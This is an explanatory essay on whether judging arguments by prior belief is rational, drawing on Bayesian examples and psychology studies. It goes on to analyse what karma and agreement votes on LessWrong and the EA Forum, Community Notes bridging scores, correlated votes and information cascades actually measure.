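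If people choose essays in the same way, most of an essay's readers agree with it before they begin. Its ratings then come mainly from people who judge it leniently, while many who would judge it more strictly never read it.

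## Whether judging an argument by prior belief is a mistake

Readers who think less of an argument because they doubt its conclusion may be reasoning well, since a surprising conclusion is some evidence that the source or the method is faulty. Someone who hears from a neighbour that there is a fox in the garden will probably believe it, but if the neighbour reports a giraffe, the same person will start to wonder whether the neighbour is reliable.

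### What a surprising claim reveals about its source

Suppose two readers can't check a source's work, and both think the source has a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable source always asserts the truth, and an unreliable one picks a side at random. The source then asserts that the four-day working week raises output. One reader had given this claim a 90% chance of being true, and the other 10%.

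To the first reader, a reliable source had a 90% chance of saying this and an unreliable one had a 50% chance. To the second reader, the chances were 10% and 50%. The probability that the source is reliable is now:

First reader: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

Second reader: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17

Both readers started with the same trust in the source, read the same words and calculated correctly, but one now trusts it almost four times as much as the other.

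This defence works only if reliable sources reach the reader's preferred conclusion more often than unreliable ones do. Suppose an unreliable source is a paid campaigner who always says that the four-day week raises output. The first reader's trust in the source should then fall from 50% to 47%, because the campaigner was even more likely than an honest source to say this. A supporter of the four-day week who trusts the source more after hearing the claim is making a mistake.

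### Scientists judging research

In the first study in Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), graduate students in the sciences gave better ratings to research reports whose conclusions they agreed with. Koehler called this an agreement effect, and it was larger among students with strong beliefs. Kaplan's *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning* (2009) summarises Koehler's explanation that scientists tend to assume a study with a welcome result was done correctly, and become sceptical when the result is unwelcome.

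Koehler then surveyed scientists on opposite sides of a dispute about telepathy. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and roughly 74 of the parapsychologists (38%) and 39 of the sceptics (30%) replied. Each respondent assessed a made-up report of a ganzfeld experiment, in which a "receiver" tries to identify what a "sender" elsewhere is concentrating on. The report described either good or bad methods, and either positive or negative results. The good and bad methods differed, for example, in how the experimenters randomised the trials and whether the judges were blind.

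Both groups gave higher ratings to reports whose results matched their beliefs. The effect was larger among the sceptics, though the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). If the difference was real, it may be justified, because a careless experiment produces false successes when a receiver can overhear the sender. Sceptics therefore have a stronger reason to associate positive results with bad methods than believers have to associate them with good ones.

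The scientists' written comments were mostly negative, and the good studies didn't receive significantly fewer criticisms than the bad ones. But the sceptics criticised the good study less than the bad one, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally.

Koehler also found that agreement affected general judgements, such as overall methodological quality, more than specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. This fits the defence, because a surprising result can point to mistakes that a report doesn't mention but reveals little about a procedure the report describes. Koehler's Bayesian analysis suggested that the pattern might be justified, but he gave arguments against judging research in this way.

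Judging arguments by prior belief may lead a whole field to filter out surprising results. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 journal reviewers to judge manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were harsher when the results went against their own views. If editors follow these reviewers' recommendations, a journal will mostly publish what its field already expects, and later readers may mistake the resulting consensus for independent confirmation.

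Expertise doesn't seem to stop prior beliefs from affecting judgment. *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* (Doebel and Hassani, 2023) found that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced psychological scientists more than undergraduates. The experts were better judges in one respect, since only graduate students and academic staff noticed when an experiment's results were weak. Perhaps experts rely more on their beliefs because those beliefs are better founded, but an expert with a mistaken belief would rely on it too.

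The defence of judging arguments by prior belief doesn't extend to judging them by what readers want to be true. In four studies with 4,010 people, *Of preferences and priors* compared people who rated the quality of a politically relevant study after learning its results with people who rated it before. Preferences and prior beliefs each independently biased the ratings. Hoping that a policy works is not evidence that a study in its favour was well run, so at least part of the bias was a mistake.

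### Two meanings of a strong argument

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford developed a Bayesian account of argument strength, which treats an argument as a claim plus evidence for it. On this account, how convinced a reader should be depends on the reader's prior belief and the likelihood ratio of the evidence. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) extends the account to cover the reliability of sources.

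The source's reliability also affects that ratio. An argument should change few minds if either its evidence is poor or nobody trusts its source. In two experiments, Hahn and colleagues found that people combined evidence quality and source reliability roughly as the account predicts, by multiplying their effects instead of adding them.

On this account, "a strong argument" could mean one with a high likelihood ratio or one that leaves the reader convinced. In the version of the four-day week example where the source guesses when unreliable, it had a 75% chance of making the claim if the claim was true and a 25% chance if it was false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, whatever the reader believed beforehand. The first reader's belief in the claim rises from 90% to 96%, and the second's from 10% to 25%. They should agree on the argument's strength if they rate it by its likelihood ratio,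 but they will disagree, without either making an error, if they rate it by how convinced they are at the end.

Some participants in the belief-consistency experiments may have been answering the second question. That excuse is weaker for the students whom Edwards and Smith told to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the reason. Whether an argument is circular, for example, doesn't depend on whether the reader believes its conclusion. The source's reliability doesn't matter to this kind of judgment either, because the reader has the whole argument.

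### A formula for bias

Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, model readers whose prior belief changes the likelihood ratio itself. Turned round so that a higher ratio means stronger support, their formula is:

perceived ratio = likelihood ratio × (1 + prior oddsᵞ) / 2

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that affects how strongly belief distorts the ratio. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a reader thinks the claim is 90% likely to be true. The reader's odds are 9 to 1, and the square root of 9 is 3, so under the formula this reader doubles the ratio of every argument. A reader at 10% multiplies it by two-thirds, and a neutral reader leaves it unchanged. The formula reproduces three experimental findings: people favour arguments for their own side, neutral people show no such bias, and stronger beliefs produce a stronger bias.

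Baccini and Hartmann argue that judging an argument by prior belief can be rational. Besides the argument itself, the reader learns whether the claim fits their background beliefs, and a claim that fits well with everything else a person knows is more likely to be true. Under certain conditions, adding this second piece of evidence gives the same result as the formula.

The obvious objection is that the reader uses the same belief twice, since the 90% presumably already reflects how well the claim fits. Baccini and Hartmann accept that fit affects the prior, but say the reader is now asking whether the claim fits in light of the new argument, which is a different question. This reply is fair when an argument reveals a new connection. For instance, a factory manager who reads an argument that tired workers make costly mistakes may remember accident records that she had never linked to working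 hours.

But the formula gives the bonus to every argument. Suppose the reader at 90% reads two arguments that have nothing to do with the claim, so each has a true ratio of 1. The first raises the reader's confidence to 95% and the second raises it to 98%, which is more than two irrelevant arguments can justify.

The order of reading also matters. A neutral reader who meets an argument with a likelihood ratio of 2 for a claim, then an equally strong one against it, ends with about 55% confidence in the claim, or about 46% if the order is reversed. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives 50% in either order.

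### When only opponents look for flaws

Readers can also use their beliefs to decide where to look for mistakes. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly illustrates this with Cebes, who hears Socrates argue in Plato's dialogue that the soul is immortal. Kelly imagines that Cebes is sure it isn't. In one version, Cebes reasons that the argument must contain a flaw because its conclusion is false. In the other, his disbelief makes him examine the argument unusually closely, and he finds a word whose meaning changes halfway through.

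Kelly thinks the first response is generally illegitimate, because a person who reasons that way can dismiss any evidence as misleading. One exception is that Zeno's contemporaries were right to reject his arguments that nothing moves, even if they couldn't say why the arguments failed. The second response is sound because Cebes can point to the flaw, which would be just as real if a believer in immortality had found it.

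Such scrutiny doesn't always turn up real flaws. Kaplan interviewed ten students about three studies. All ten had taken a statistics course, and nine had received an A. They criticised the experimental design of only one study, on extrasensory perception, whose results almost all of them found unbelievable. One objected that receivers chose from only four targets and suggested using thirty. But Kaplan worked out that, with thirty targets and 450 trials, a success rate of 6% would be as statistically significant as the original result. Some students said they would need to see success rates of 45% to 95%.

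Kelly defends examining unwelcome evidence more closely, since time is limited and scientists also concentrate on results that their theories can't explain. But this habit can mislead a reader even when every flaw they find is real. Suppose a reader collects ten essays on each side of a question, and five on each side have a serious flaw. The reader finds four of the flawed essays on the opposing side but only one on their own. Nine essays on their own side now seem sound, against six on the other, although each side really has five. The same detection bias makes heavily searched libraries look worse than obscure ones.

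A reader who knew those rates could correct for them by assuming that about four of the nine surviving essays had flaws nobody had looked for. Kelly similarly thinks that people who don't know about the skew can reasonably believe what their evidence supports, just as someone who hears only bad things about a stranger can reasonably think badly of him. But people who learn of the skew, including anyone who has read the experiments on prior belief, should become less confident in their long-held views.

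Other philosophers disagree about the first group. In *Affective polarization, evidence, and evidentialism*, McWilliams (2021) examines evidentialism, the theory that only a person's evidence determines whether their belief is justified. She argues that most of us feel that biased evidence-gathering undermines a belief, but that evidentialism can't explain why, which is a reason to doubt that the theory is complete. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) replies to Kelly by separating good forms of uneven scrutiny from bad ones.

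Kelly is stricter about giving unwelcome evidence less weight. Lord, Ross and Lepper, who ran the 1979 death penalty experiment, thought it reasonable to trust a study more when it agrees with a well-supported belief. Kelly objects that this makes a person's conclusion depend on which evidence they happened to see first, as it did for the neutral reader in Baccini and Hartmann's model.

The source example avoids this problem only if readers revise their trust in earlier sources. Suppose a reader starts with 50% belief in a claim and 50% trust in each source. When one source asserts the claim, belief rises to 75% and trust in that source stays at 50%. When a second, independent source asserts the opposite, belief returns to 50% and trust in the second source falls to 33%. Trust in the first source should then fall to 33% too, because at least one of the two must have been guessing. A reader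 who voted for the first essay before opening the second would have to go back and reconsider that vote.

### Rating an argument badly but learning from it

In the original example, the reader who began at 10% had a low opinion of the source but still moved 15 percentage points towards its claim. The believer, who thought much better of the source, moved only 6 points. So low ratings don't by themselves show that people refuse to learn.

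Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, measured both ratings and changes of opinion. They asked 124 students for their views on six issues, including abortion, animal testing and school uniforms. Each student then read six arguments of about 120 words on each of three issues. On one issue all six arguments supported a policy, on another all six opposed one, and on the third they were evenly divided.

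The students rated arguments higher when they agreed with them, and the effect grew steadily with the strength of their opinion. But on average their opinions moved towards the arguments they had read, whichever side they started on. The average opinion of those who read a mixture of arguments didn't change, and students on opposite sides didn't grow further apart. This counts against the claim by Lord, Ross and Lepper that mixed evidence makes people more extreme.

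Students also moved towards moderate views on issues they had read nothing about, so not every shift came from the arguments. They answered the second set of questions in the same session, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), Guess and Coppock report three survey experiments with larger samples, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They found no evidence that unwelcome information made people hold their original views more strongly.

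Biased ratings may still slow learning. Bardolph and Coulson's students moved further towards arguments they rated highly, and they tended to rate unwelcome arguments lower. Someone who mostly reads welcome essays, and learns a lot from each but only a little from each unwelcome one, could become more certain over the years without ever moving away from the evidence.

The psychologist Hugo Mercier argues in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016) that people are biased when they produce arguments but demanding and objective when they evaluate other people's. In his example, Martin tells Sarah that a flat in Brooklyn would shorten his journey to work. She can count this in its favour and still prefer the flat in Soho. Refusing a conclusion, then, doesn't prove that someone has misjudged the argument. But participants in the belief-consistency experiments were asked about the arguments themselves,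 and there was still a gap, so people's evaluations can't be as objective as Mercier suggests.

On the standard Bayesian view, nobody should expect to become more confident on average by reading more. Before hearing the source, the reader at 90% should see a 70% chance of rising to about 96% and a 30% chance of falling to 75%, which averages out at 90%. Readers can test themselves against this standard, and those who expect to finish any debate more convinced, whatever the other side says, fail it. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that it can be rational to predict which way one's beliefs will change. The forum essay *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes this.

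Readers can also grow more confident in opposite views without breaking any Bayesian rule. Different views on the claim alone don't produce this in the models that Henderson and Gebharter examine in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*. The readers must also expect different things of the sources. Suppose two people are both at 50% on whether the death penalty deters murder. Each gives one newspaper an 80% chance of being reliable and the other 20%, but they trust opposite papers. If the paper the first person trusts says that the death penalty deters murder and the other says that it doesn't, the first person goes to 86% and the second to 14%.

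Judging by prior belief can lead readers to trust the same source to different degrees. After the source praised the four-day week, one reader gave it a 64% chance of being reliable and the other gave it 17%. If the source then makes a claim about an unrelated subject on which both readers are neutral, the first should become 82% confident in the claim and the second only 58%. A forum author who has annoyed some readers once may therefore persuade them less on other topics, and some of their caution will be reasonable.

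### What reasonable votes add up to

Suppose a forum has 1,000 readers. Of these, 800 think the claim about the four-day week is 90% likely to be true, and the other 200 think it is 10% likely. Two equally trusted authors publish essays, one for the claim and one against it, and the readers can't check either author's work. Each reader votes for an essay if, after reading it, they think its author is more likely than not to be reliable.

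The essay in favour gets 800 votes and the one against gets 200. On a forum with the opposite mix of readers, the same two essays would get 200 and 800. Every reader has followed the rules of probability, and the totals reflect only what the audience believed beforehand. If the site had instead asked readers how far each essay changed their odds, the two would have tied, because each essay tripled every reader's odds on its conclusion.

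Those 800 votes may still be evidence about the four-day week if the voters formed their beliefs independently, for example by working shorter weeks at different companies. But a member who got the belief from the forum and then treats the votes as new evidence for it is counting the forum's opinion twice.

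## What votes and karma on essays record

The forum in that example showed both essays to all 1,000 readers and gave each reader one equal vote. On a real forum, most members never open most posts, and some members' votes count several times as much as others'. A post's karma, its weighted total of votes for and against, therefore depends on who saw the post and who voted, as well as on what they thought of it.

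Two related forums offer unusually good data on this because their readers have gone back to old posts and voted again on which ones were valuable. The forums are LessWrong, which is about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and the EA Forum, where members of the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good.

### How a post collects karma

Both sites use karma to help order the front page. A post with high karma stays there longer, so more people see it and can upvote it. Researchers have studied this feedback loop elsewhere by adding artificial votes.

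Members can vote for or against a post, and each vote can be ordinary or strong. On LessWrong, a new member's vote of either kind is worth one point. At 1,000 karma, an ordinary vote is worth 2 points and a strong vote 6, and at 25,000 karma a strong vote is worth 10. In the discussion *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, EA Forum members with a lot of karma report that their ordinary votes are worth 2 points and their strong votes 8.

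Weighting votes by the voter's karma probably reinforces any lean a forum already has, because members earn karma by writing things that earlier voters liked. Defenders of weighting usually argue that it stops a sudden wave of newcomers from taking over the site.

Very different votes can add up to the same karma. A post gets 30 karma from fifteen members whose ordinary votes are worth 2 each, or from five members whose strong votes are worth 6 each. If every vote is worth 1, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes has the same 20 karma as a post with 20 upvotes and no downvotes.

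Members also mean different things by a vote. LessWrong encourages them to vote for what they want to see more of, and the EA Forum's guidance mentions wanting others to see a post and generally liking it. Neither site asks members to judge whether the conclusion is true. Some people vote to move the total towards the number they think a post deserves, and one member of the LessWrong team guessed from interviews that 30% to 60% of users do this. If they think a post deserves 40 karma, they will upvote it at 20 and leave it alone at 45, even though their opinion of it hasn't changed.

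### Karma against later judgement

LessWrong holds an annual Review, in which members vote on posts at least a year after publication. The first Review covered posts from 2018, and only members with at least 1,000 karma could vote. According to *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, 59 of the 430 eligible members took part and judged 75 posts. Each voter had 500 points, and stronger votes used disproportionately more of them.

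The correlation between a post's karma and its Review score was 0.355, though with so few posts, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.54. The correlation rose to 0.425 without one outlier, *Affordance Widths*, which scored −140 in the Review, apparently because voters didn't want its author in a book of the site's best writing. Karma accounts for 13% of the variation in Review scores (the square of the correlation), or 18% without the outlier.

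The Review scores were noisy too. The median post had 17 voters, and a change of 10 to 15 points could move a post about ten places in the ranking. One voter used 465 points on a single vote of −30.

The 0.355 correlation between karma and Review scores doesn't measure how well karma tracks quality, because many of the same people voted both times. Those who liked a post in 2018 because they agreed with it probably still agreed with it at the Review, so the two scores would match however weak the argument was.

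People also voted mostly on posts they had read, and more of them had read the high-karma ones. Suppose 30 voters have read one post and 10 have read another, and each voter gives the post they read a score of 4. The totals are 120 and 40, although the readers thought equally well of both.

Shared voters and unequal readership both tend to raise the correlation, but random noise and the nomination requirement tend to lower it. A post reached the Review's vote only if somebody thought it good enough to nominate, and leaving out the weakest posts tends to weaken a correlation. The true link between karma and quality could therefore be stronger or weaker than the measured correlation.

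One reader of the results noticed that Review scores rose with karma up to about 150 and then showed no clear pattern. This might mean that people keep adding votes to posts that are already popular. Another reader pointed out that until June 2018 every vote on LessWrong counted at full strength, which might have inflated some of the highest totals.

Later Reviews have had more voters, though the published numbers allow only a rougher comparison. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that members published 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671, from which 363 voters chose a top 50. *The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents*, written before that vote, counts 364 posts from 2024 with at least 100 karma. At least 314 of them, or 86%, must have missed the top 50.

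Even so, 100 karma was probably a useful sign that a post would win. If all 50 winners had that much, so did about 7% of the other posts, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 15. If only half of the winners had it, the ratio was about 7. Both are much higher than the 1.5 in the invented example about libraries.

But the Review isn't independent of karma. LessWrong considers posts with 100 karma by default, and it weights Review votes by the same strong-vote power that it uses for karma. The Review also can't find good posts that everyone overlooked. Of the posts from 2024, 86% received no nominations, and the figures in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* put the share at 89% for the year before.

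Voters in the Review also judge more than whether a post is true. The scale in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* runs roughly from "good" (1 point) through "important" (4) to "extremely important" (9). A post can be important because it started a useful argument, even if its conclusion was wrong.

The essay about selling dollars describes betting in an online prediction market against high-karma posts that were never likely to win. Its examples include a fundraising appeal, an April Fools' joke and the announcement of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's death. People had good reasons to vote for that announcement, such as expressing respect or helping others hear the news, but these were unrelated to the strength of an argument.

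The EA Forum held a similar vote on the best posts of its first decade. In *Improving Karma*, Young (2022) compared the top 150 posts in that vote with the top 371 by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.47, but more than half of the 150 posts weren't in the karma list. Young gave each of these an arbitrary karma rank of 1,000, so the correlation depends partly on that choice. The missing posts are better evidence that members later value many posts that didn't rank high in karma.

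Another EA Forum member compared the karma of eight prize-winning posts with one researcher's estimates of their value, measured in research papers of a standard quality. The correlation was 0.4, with a p-value of 0.3. Eight posts are too few to be conclusive, since the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. The comparison also included no bad posts, because all eight had won prizes.

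The fitted line implied that an excellent blog post gets about four more points of karma than a good one. That is hard to believe, but it illustrates a limit of voting. If one post is a hundred times as useful as another, its readers can't cast a hundred times as many votes.

The EA Forum has also tried to find posts with too little karma. For *Posts from 2022 you thought were valuable or underrated*, the organisers divided the number of people who had marked a post "most valuable" by the post's karma to the power of 1.5. A post with 10 marks and 100 karma scores 0.010, while one with 2 marks and 25 karma scores 0.016, so it counts as more underrated. The formula partly corrects for the advantage of a large audience, but a post that nobody opened still scores zero.

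### Broad topics, easy reading and the right audience

The ten highest-karma posts on the EA Forum in 2022 were all about the effective altruism community. But posts about the community received less than a third of all karma that year, so the top ten were a poor guide to what members read and discussed.

Two of the forum's staff attribute this to how many people feel able to judge a post. Members specialise in different subjects, such as animal welfare or forecasting, but nearly all have opinions about the community. Suppose a forum has 1,000 active readers. If 900 of them understand a post about how the movement spends its money, and 30% of those vote for it, it gets 270 votes. If 60 understand a post about a statistical problem in malaria trials, and 90% of those vote for it, it gets 54. The first post gets five times as many votes, although the people who understood the second were three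 times as likely to vote for it.

Young has a similar theory that posts do best when the typical member can understand and check them. The top ten fit this well, but 2022 was an unusual year. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's main funders, collapsed that November, and members had a lot to say about it. Community posts can also be valuable, since advice that helps 500 people slightly may do more good than a technical result that helps five.

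The evidence on ease of reading is mostly members' accounts of their own habits. One said they read too many community posts because these take less energy, but saved almost all their votes for technical ones. If many people did this, easy posts would have a bigger advantage in readers than in karma. Ease of reading can be defended in the same way as convenience in libraries, since a clear post is more useful than an obscure one with the same content. Readers are also more likely to notice a bad argument in a clear post.

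Audience fit, meaning how well a post suits the people who see it, is easier to study because authors often publish the same text on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. Kniejski (2025), in *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, sorted 189 such posts by topic and estimated how LessWrong karma rose with EA Forum karma within each topic.

| Topic | Posts | LessWrong karma per 100 EA Forum karma |
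|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
| AI safety: risks, scenarios and other | 71 | 151 |
| AI safety: advice and hiring | 31 | 97 |
| AI safety: news and facts | 32 | 81 |
| Comparing causes and maximising impact | 24 | 43 |
| Other causes, mostly animal welfare and biosecurity | 11 | 35 |

If a post about rationality and a post about animal welfare each have 100 karma on the EA Forum, the model predicts 161 karma on LessWrong for the rationality post and 35 for the animal welfare post. Each post has the same text on both sites, so the quality of the text can't explain why the predicted karma is higher for one and lower for the other.

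The exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern. Kniejski's model assumes that a post with no karma on one forum would get none on the other. A few extreme posts also affect the results a lot, such as an announcement of a YouTube channel that got 243 karma on the EA Forum and 54 on LessWrong. The model also can't separate agreement from interest. A LessWrong member who rejects the case for animal welfare and one who never thinks about the subject may both fail to vote for a post about it.

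The size of a post's potential audience explains the forum's top posts of 2022 at least as well as agreement does, without assuming that voters are biased. The forum data therefore don't show that agreement is the main cause of high karma.

### Karma as a guide to what to read

Some EA Forum members reply that there is nothing wrong with this, because karma is meant to direct attention, not to certify quality. A member of the forum's staff described karma's main purposes as ordering the front page and showing people what to read. Another member argued that a general reader gets more from an accessible post than from a technical one, even a very good one. Most readers don't have the expertise to judge a specialised post.

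The same member thought that karma misses many good posts but rarely promotes bad ones. The first claim fits Young's finding that more than half of the top 150 posts were missing from the karma list. The second is harder to check, because although at least 86% of LessWrong's high-karma posts from 2024 missed the year's top 50, they may still have been good.

Young answers that a forum should try to show people posts they will later consider valuable, so a later vote is still a reasonable test of karma. That seems right if karma is meant to save readers time. But a news item can be worth reading today and worthless in two years, and it would count as a failure under this test.

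This reply doesn't help the reader who believed an essay about the four-day week because it had 400 votes. If karma only records what others found worth opening, it gives readers little reason to accept an essay's conclusion. Authors can misread karma too. The staff who explained the top ten worried about an author who gets a little karma for a careful post about randomised trials, then a lot for a quick complaint about the site's font. After a few such experiences, that author may start writing about fonts.

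### Separate votes for agreement

A site can also ask people directly whether they agree. In 2022 LessWrong and then the EA Forum added a second vote to new comments. Members use the first vote to say whether they want others to see a comment and the second to say whether they agree with it. Agreement votes don't affect the author's karma or the order of the comments.

Critics doubted that people would separate upvoting a comment from agreeing with it. One EA Forum member wrote that they couldn't imagine strongly disagreeing with a comment while wanting more people to see it. Others then upvoted that comment and marked that they disagreed with it. One of them explained that it was a sensible argument for a position they didn't hold.

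A member who plotted the EA Forum's comments from 2022 still found a strong relationship between karma and agreement. The belief-consistency effect would produce this, because people think better of comments they agree with. But careful voters might also produce it, if they tend to agree with true comments and true comments tend to be useful.

A third explanation for the correlation between karma and agreement is the number of readers. Suppose every ten readers add 3 points of karma and 2 of agreement to a comment. A comment with 20 readers gets 6 and 4, and one with 200 readers gets 60 and 40. Across many such comments, the two scores would be almost perfectly correlated, even if nobody's opinion of quality depended on agreement. To rule this out, someone would have to divide both scores by the number of readers, or compare comments that the same people had seen.

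One member noticed that the comments with the most agreement in 2022 were all defences against criticism, mostly of the movement's leaders. This may be because most members supported the leaders. It may also be because arguments about leadership attract large audiences, and because established members, who may be more inclined to defend the movement, have stronger votes. Agreement scores and karma both give these members' votes more weight, so neither is a simple count of people.

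The second vote is most useful when the two scores differ. A comment with high karma and a negative agreement score was upvoted by people who disagree with it. In the experiments on prior belief, readers judged arguments against their own beliefs more strictly, so an opponent's approval was better evidence that an argument was sound. One LessWrong member has asked for a way to sort comments by this combination, to find good arguments they hadn't seen before.

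The forums introduced agreement votes for comments, which are usually short. An essay may make 30 claims, and a reader who accepts 29 of them but rejects the conclusion has no obvious way to vote. Agreement votes also come from the same audience as karma. If 80% of a forum's members favour the four-day week, agreement votes on an essay supporting it would show that most voters agree, but not how much karma the essay would get from a balanced audience.

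### The bridging score

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), is meant to make that correction. Contributors write short notes on posts that may be misleading, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) reports that YouTube, TikTok and Meta have launched similar programmes.

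Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original method. It predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + item's intercept + rater's viewpoint × item's viewpoint

The overall mean reflects how often people rate notes as helpful, and leniency is how generous a particular rater is. Each viewpoint is a positive or negative number. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints raises the predicted rating if their signs match and lowers it if they differ. The program estimates the viewpoints based on which people tend to like the same notes, without being given anyone's camp.

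The item's intercept is the approval that remains after the other terms have explained as much as they can. This is the bridging score.

Suppose two camps of readers have viewpoints of 1 and −1, and the overall mean and everyone's leniency are zero. Everyone rates essay A at 0.5. The first camp rates essay B at 0.8, and the second rates it at −0.6.

| Essay | First camp's rating | Second camp's rating | Intercept | Item's viewpoint |
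|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The figures for B fit the formula because 0.1 + 0.7 is 0.8 and 0.1 − 0.7 is −0.6. If 90% of readers belong to the first camp, B's average rating is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.6) = 0.66, which is higher than A's. B has the higher average whenever the first camp makes up more than about 79% of readers, but A has the higher intercept whatever the mix.

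The same method would correct the result of the vote on the four-day week, in which two equally strong essays got 800 and 200 votes. If a vote counts as 1 and no vote as 0, each essay gets 1 from its own camp and 0 from the other, so both have an intercept of 0.5 and tie.

This works only if both camps rate the essay. If the first camp gives an essay 0.8 and nobody in the second camp reads it, an intercept of 0.8 would fit the ratings, but so would an intercept of zero and a viewpoint of 0.8. Wojcik and colleagues choose between such fits by penalizing large numbers, five times as heavily for intercepts as for viewpoints. The fit with the smallest penalty has an intercept of about 0.13 and a viewpoint of about 0.67. The essay therefore gets a low bridging score until someone from the other camp approves of it. This protects readers from partisan notes but also holds back good essays that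 only one camp has read.

Wojcik and colleagues compared bridging with Twitter's earlier rule, which selected a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. In a survey experiment in December 2021, notes that passed the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post, while notes with high bridging scores made them 41% less likely. Bridging also raised the notes' perceived helpfulness by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans, compared with the simpler methods.

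The 41% is probably too favourable, because Wojcik and colleagues used that survey to choose their algorithm. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%, though some of the notes tested may have scored too low for Twitter to show them to the public. The surveys also measured whether a note moved people away from a claim, not whether the note was correct.

An essay can get a high bridging score and still be wrong, because both camps may share its mistake. Good writing and a friendly tone can also appeal to everyone, and the formula puts that appeal into the same intercept as good evidence. An essay with a true conclusion will get a low score if one camp finds that conclusion unbearable. If only the first camp in the example knows the subject, B may well be the better essay.

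The formula also assumes that only one line of disagreement matters. If readers who disagree about politics are all young and spend a lot of time online, their shared opinions on other subjects will look like agreement across camps.

Goyal and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that the program treats new raters as neutral. It has little data on them, so their viewpoints start near zero. Approval from neutral raters counts most towards quality, so someone could use new accounts to promote a note, although the original system required at least ten ratings from each account before counting any.

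After adjusting for viewpoint, the standard method also weights all raters equally when estimating quality, including people who click almost at random. Goyal and colleagues measure how closely each rater's adjusted ratings follow the estimated quality of the notes, and give more weight to those who follow it closely. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, their version matched the standard method's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings.

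Accuracy here means closeness to the score a note ends up with after many ratings, because there is no independent record of which notes are good. In artificial data, where Goyal and colleagues set the true quality themselves, their method separated careful raters from careless ones very well. With real raters, it rewards people for agreeing with the consensus across camps. If both camps share a mistake, the raters who make it most consistently could gain the most influence.

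## How early popularity produces more popularity

The best reason to trust a vote count is that a crowd can be right more often than any of its members. The French mathematician Condorcet proved this for yes-or-no questions in 1785, in what is now called Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a claim is true. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time.

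By the same calculation, if each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. On a question that most people get wrong, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

Popularity metrics also omit the number of people who looked and weren't persuaded, which the theorem requires. An essay's 400 votes could come from 500 readers or from 50,000.

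### Votes that depend on each other

The theorem's most fragile assumption is independence. Voters who learned about a subject from the same blog will tend to make the same mistakes, and so will voters who copy each other. If r is the correlation between any two people's errors, n votes carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average of n judgements. If the judgements are independent, this is the variance of one judgement divided by n. A correlation of r between judgements multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r, which has the same effect as averaging fewer independent judgements.

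If the correlation between votes is 0.1, which is fairly weak, 10,000 votes are equivalent to about 10 independent votes. The first 100 are already equivalent to about 9, so the other 9,900 add less than one independent vote. For comparison, a majority of nine independent voters who are each right 60% of the time is correct about 73% of the time.

Hiding the vote count would stop people from copying earlier votes, but it wouldn't prevent mistakes that voters picked up from the same blog. Copying is easier to study than these shared mistakes because researchers can change the vote count people see.

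### How a cascade starts

Suppose two spreadsheet libraries, A and B, come out on the same day, and B is better. Each developer runs a quick test that picks the better library 60% of the time. They choose one after another, and each can see the earlier choices but not the other developers' test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they trust their own test.

1. The first developer's test favours A, so she chooses A.
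2. The second developer can tell what her test showed. His own test also favours A, so he chooses A too. If it had favoured B, the evidence would have been level and he would have chosen B.
3. The third developer's test favours B. But she knows of two tests that favoured A, so she chooses A.
4. The fourth developer learns nothing from the third, who would have chosen A whatever her test showed. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

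This is an information cascade, which the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992. Library A's user count keeps growing, but it still reflects only two tests. Network effects can also make an inferior library the most popular, but there are none in this example, because nobody gains from using the same library as others.

Cascades often favor the worse library. If the first two developers disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two are in the same position, so the first pair to agree starts the cascade. Both members of a pair are right 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both are wrong 16% of the time, so the worse library wins in 16 of every 52 cascades, or 31%. If 101 developers had all followed their own tests, the chance that a majority would choose the worse library would be only about 2%.

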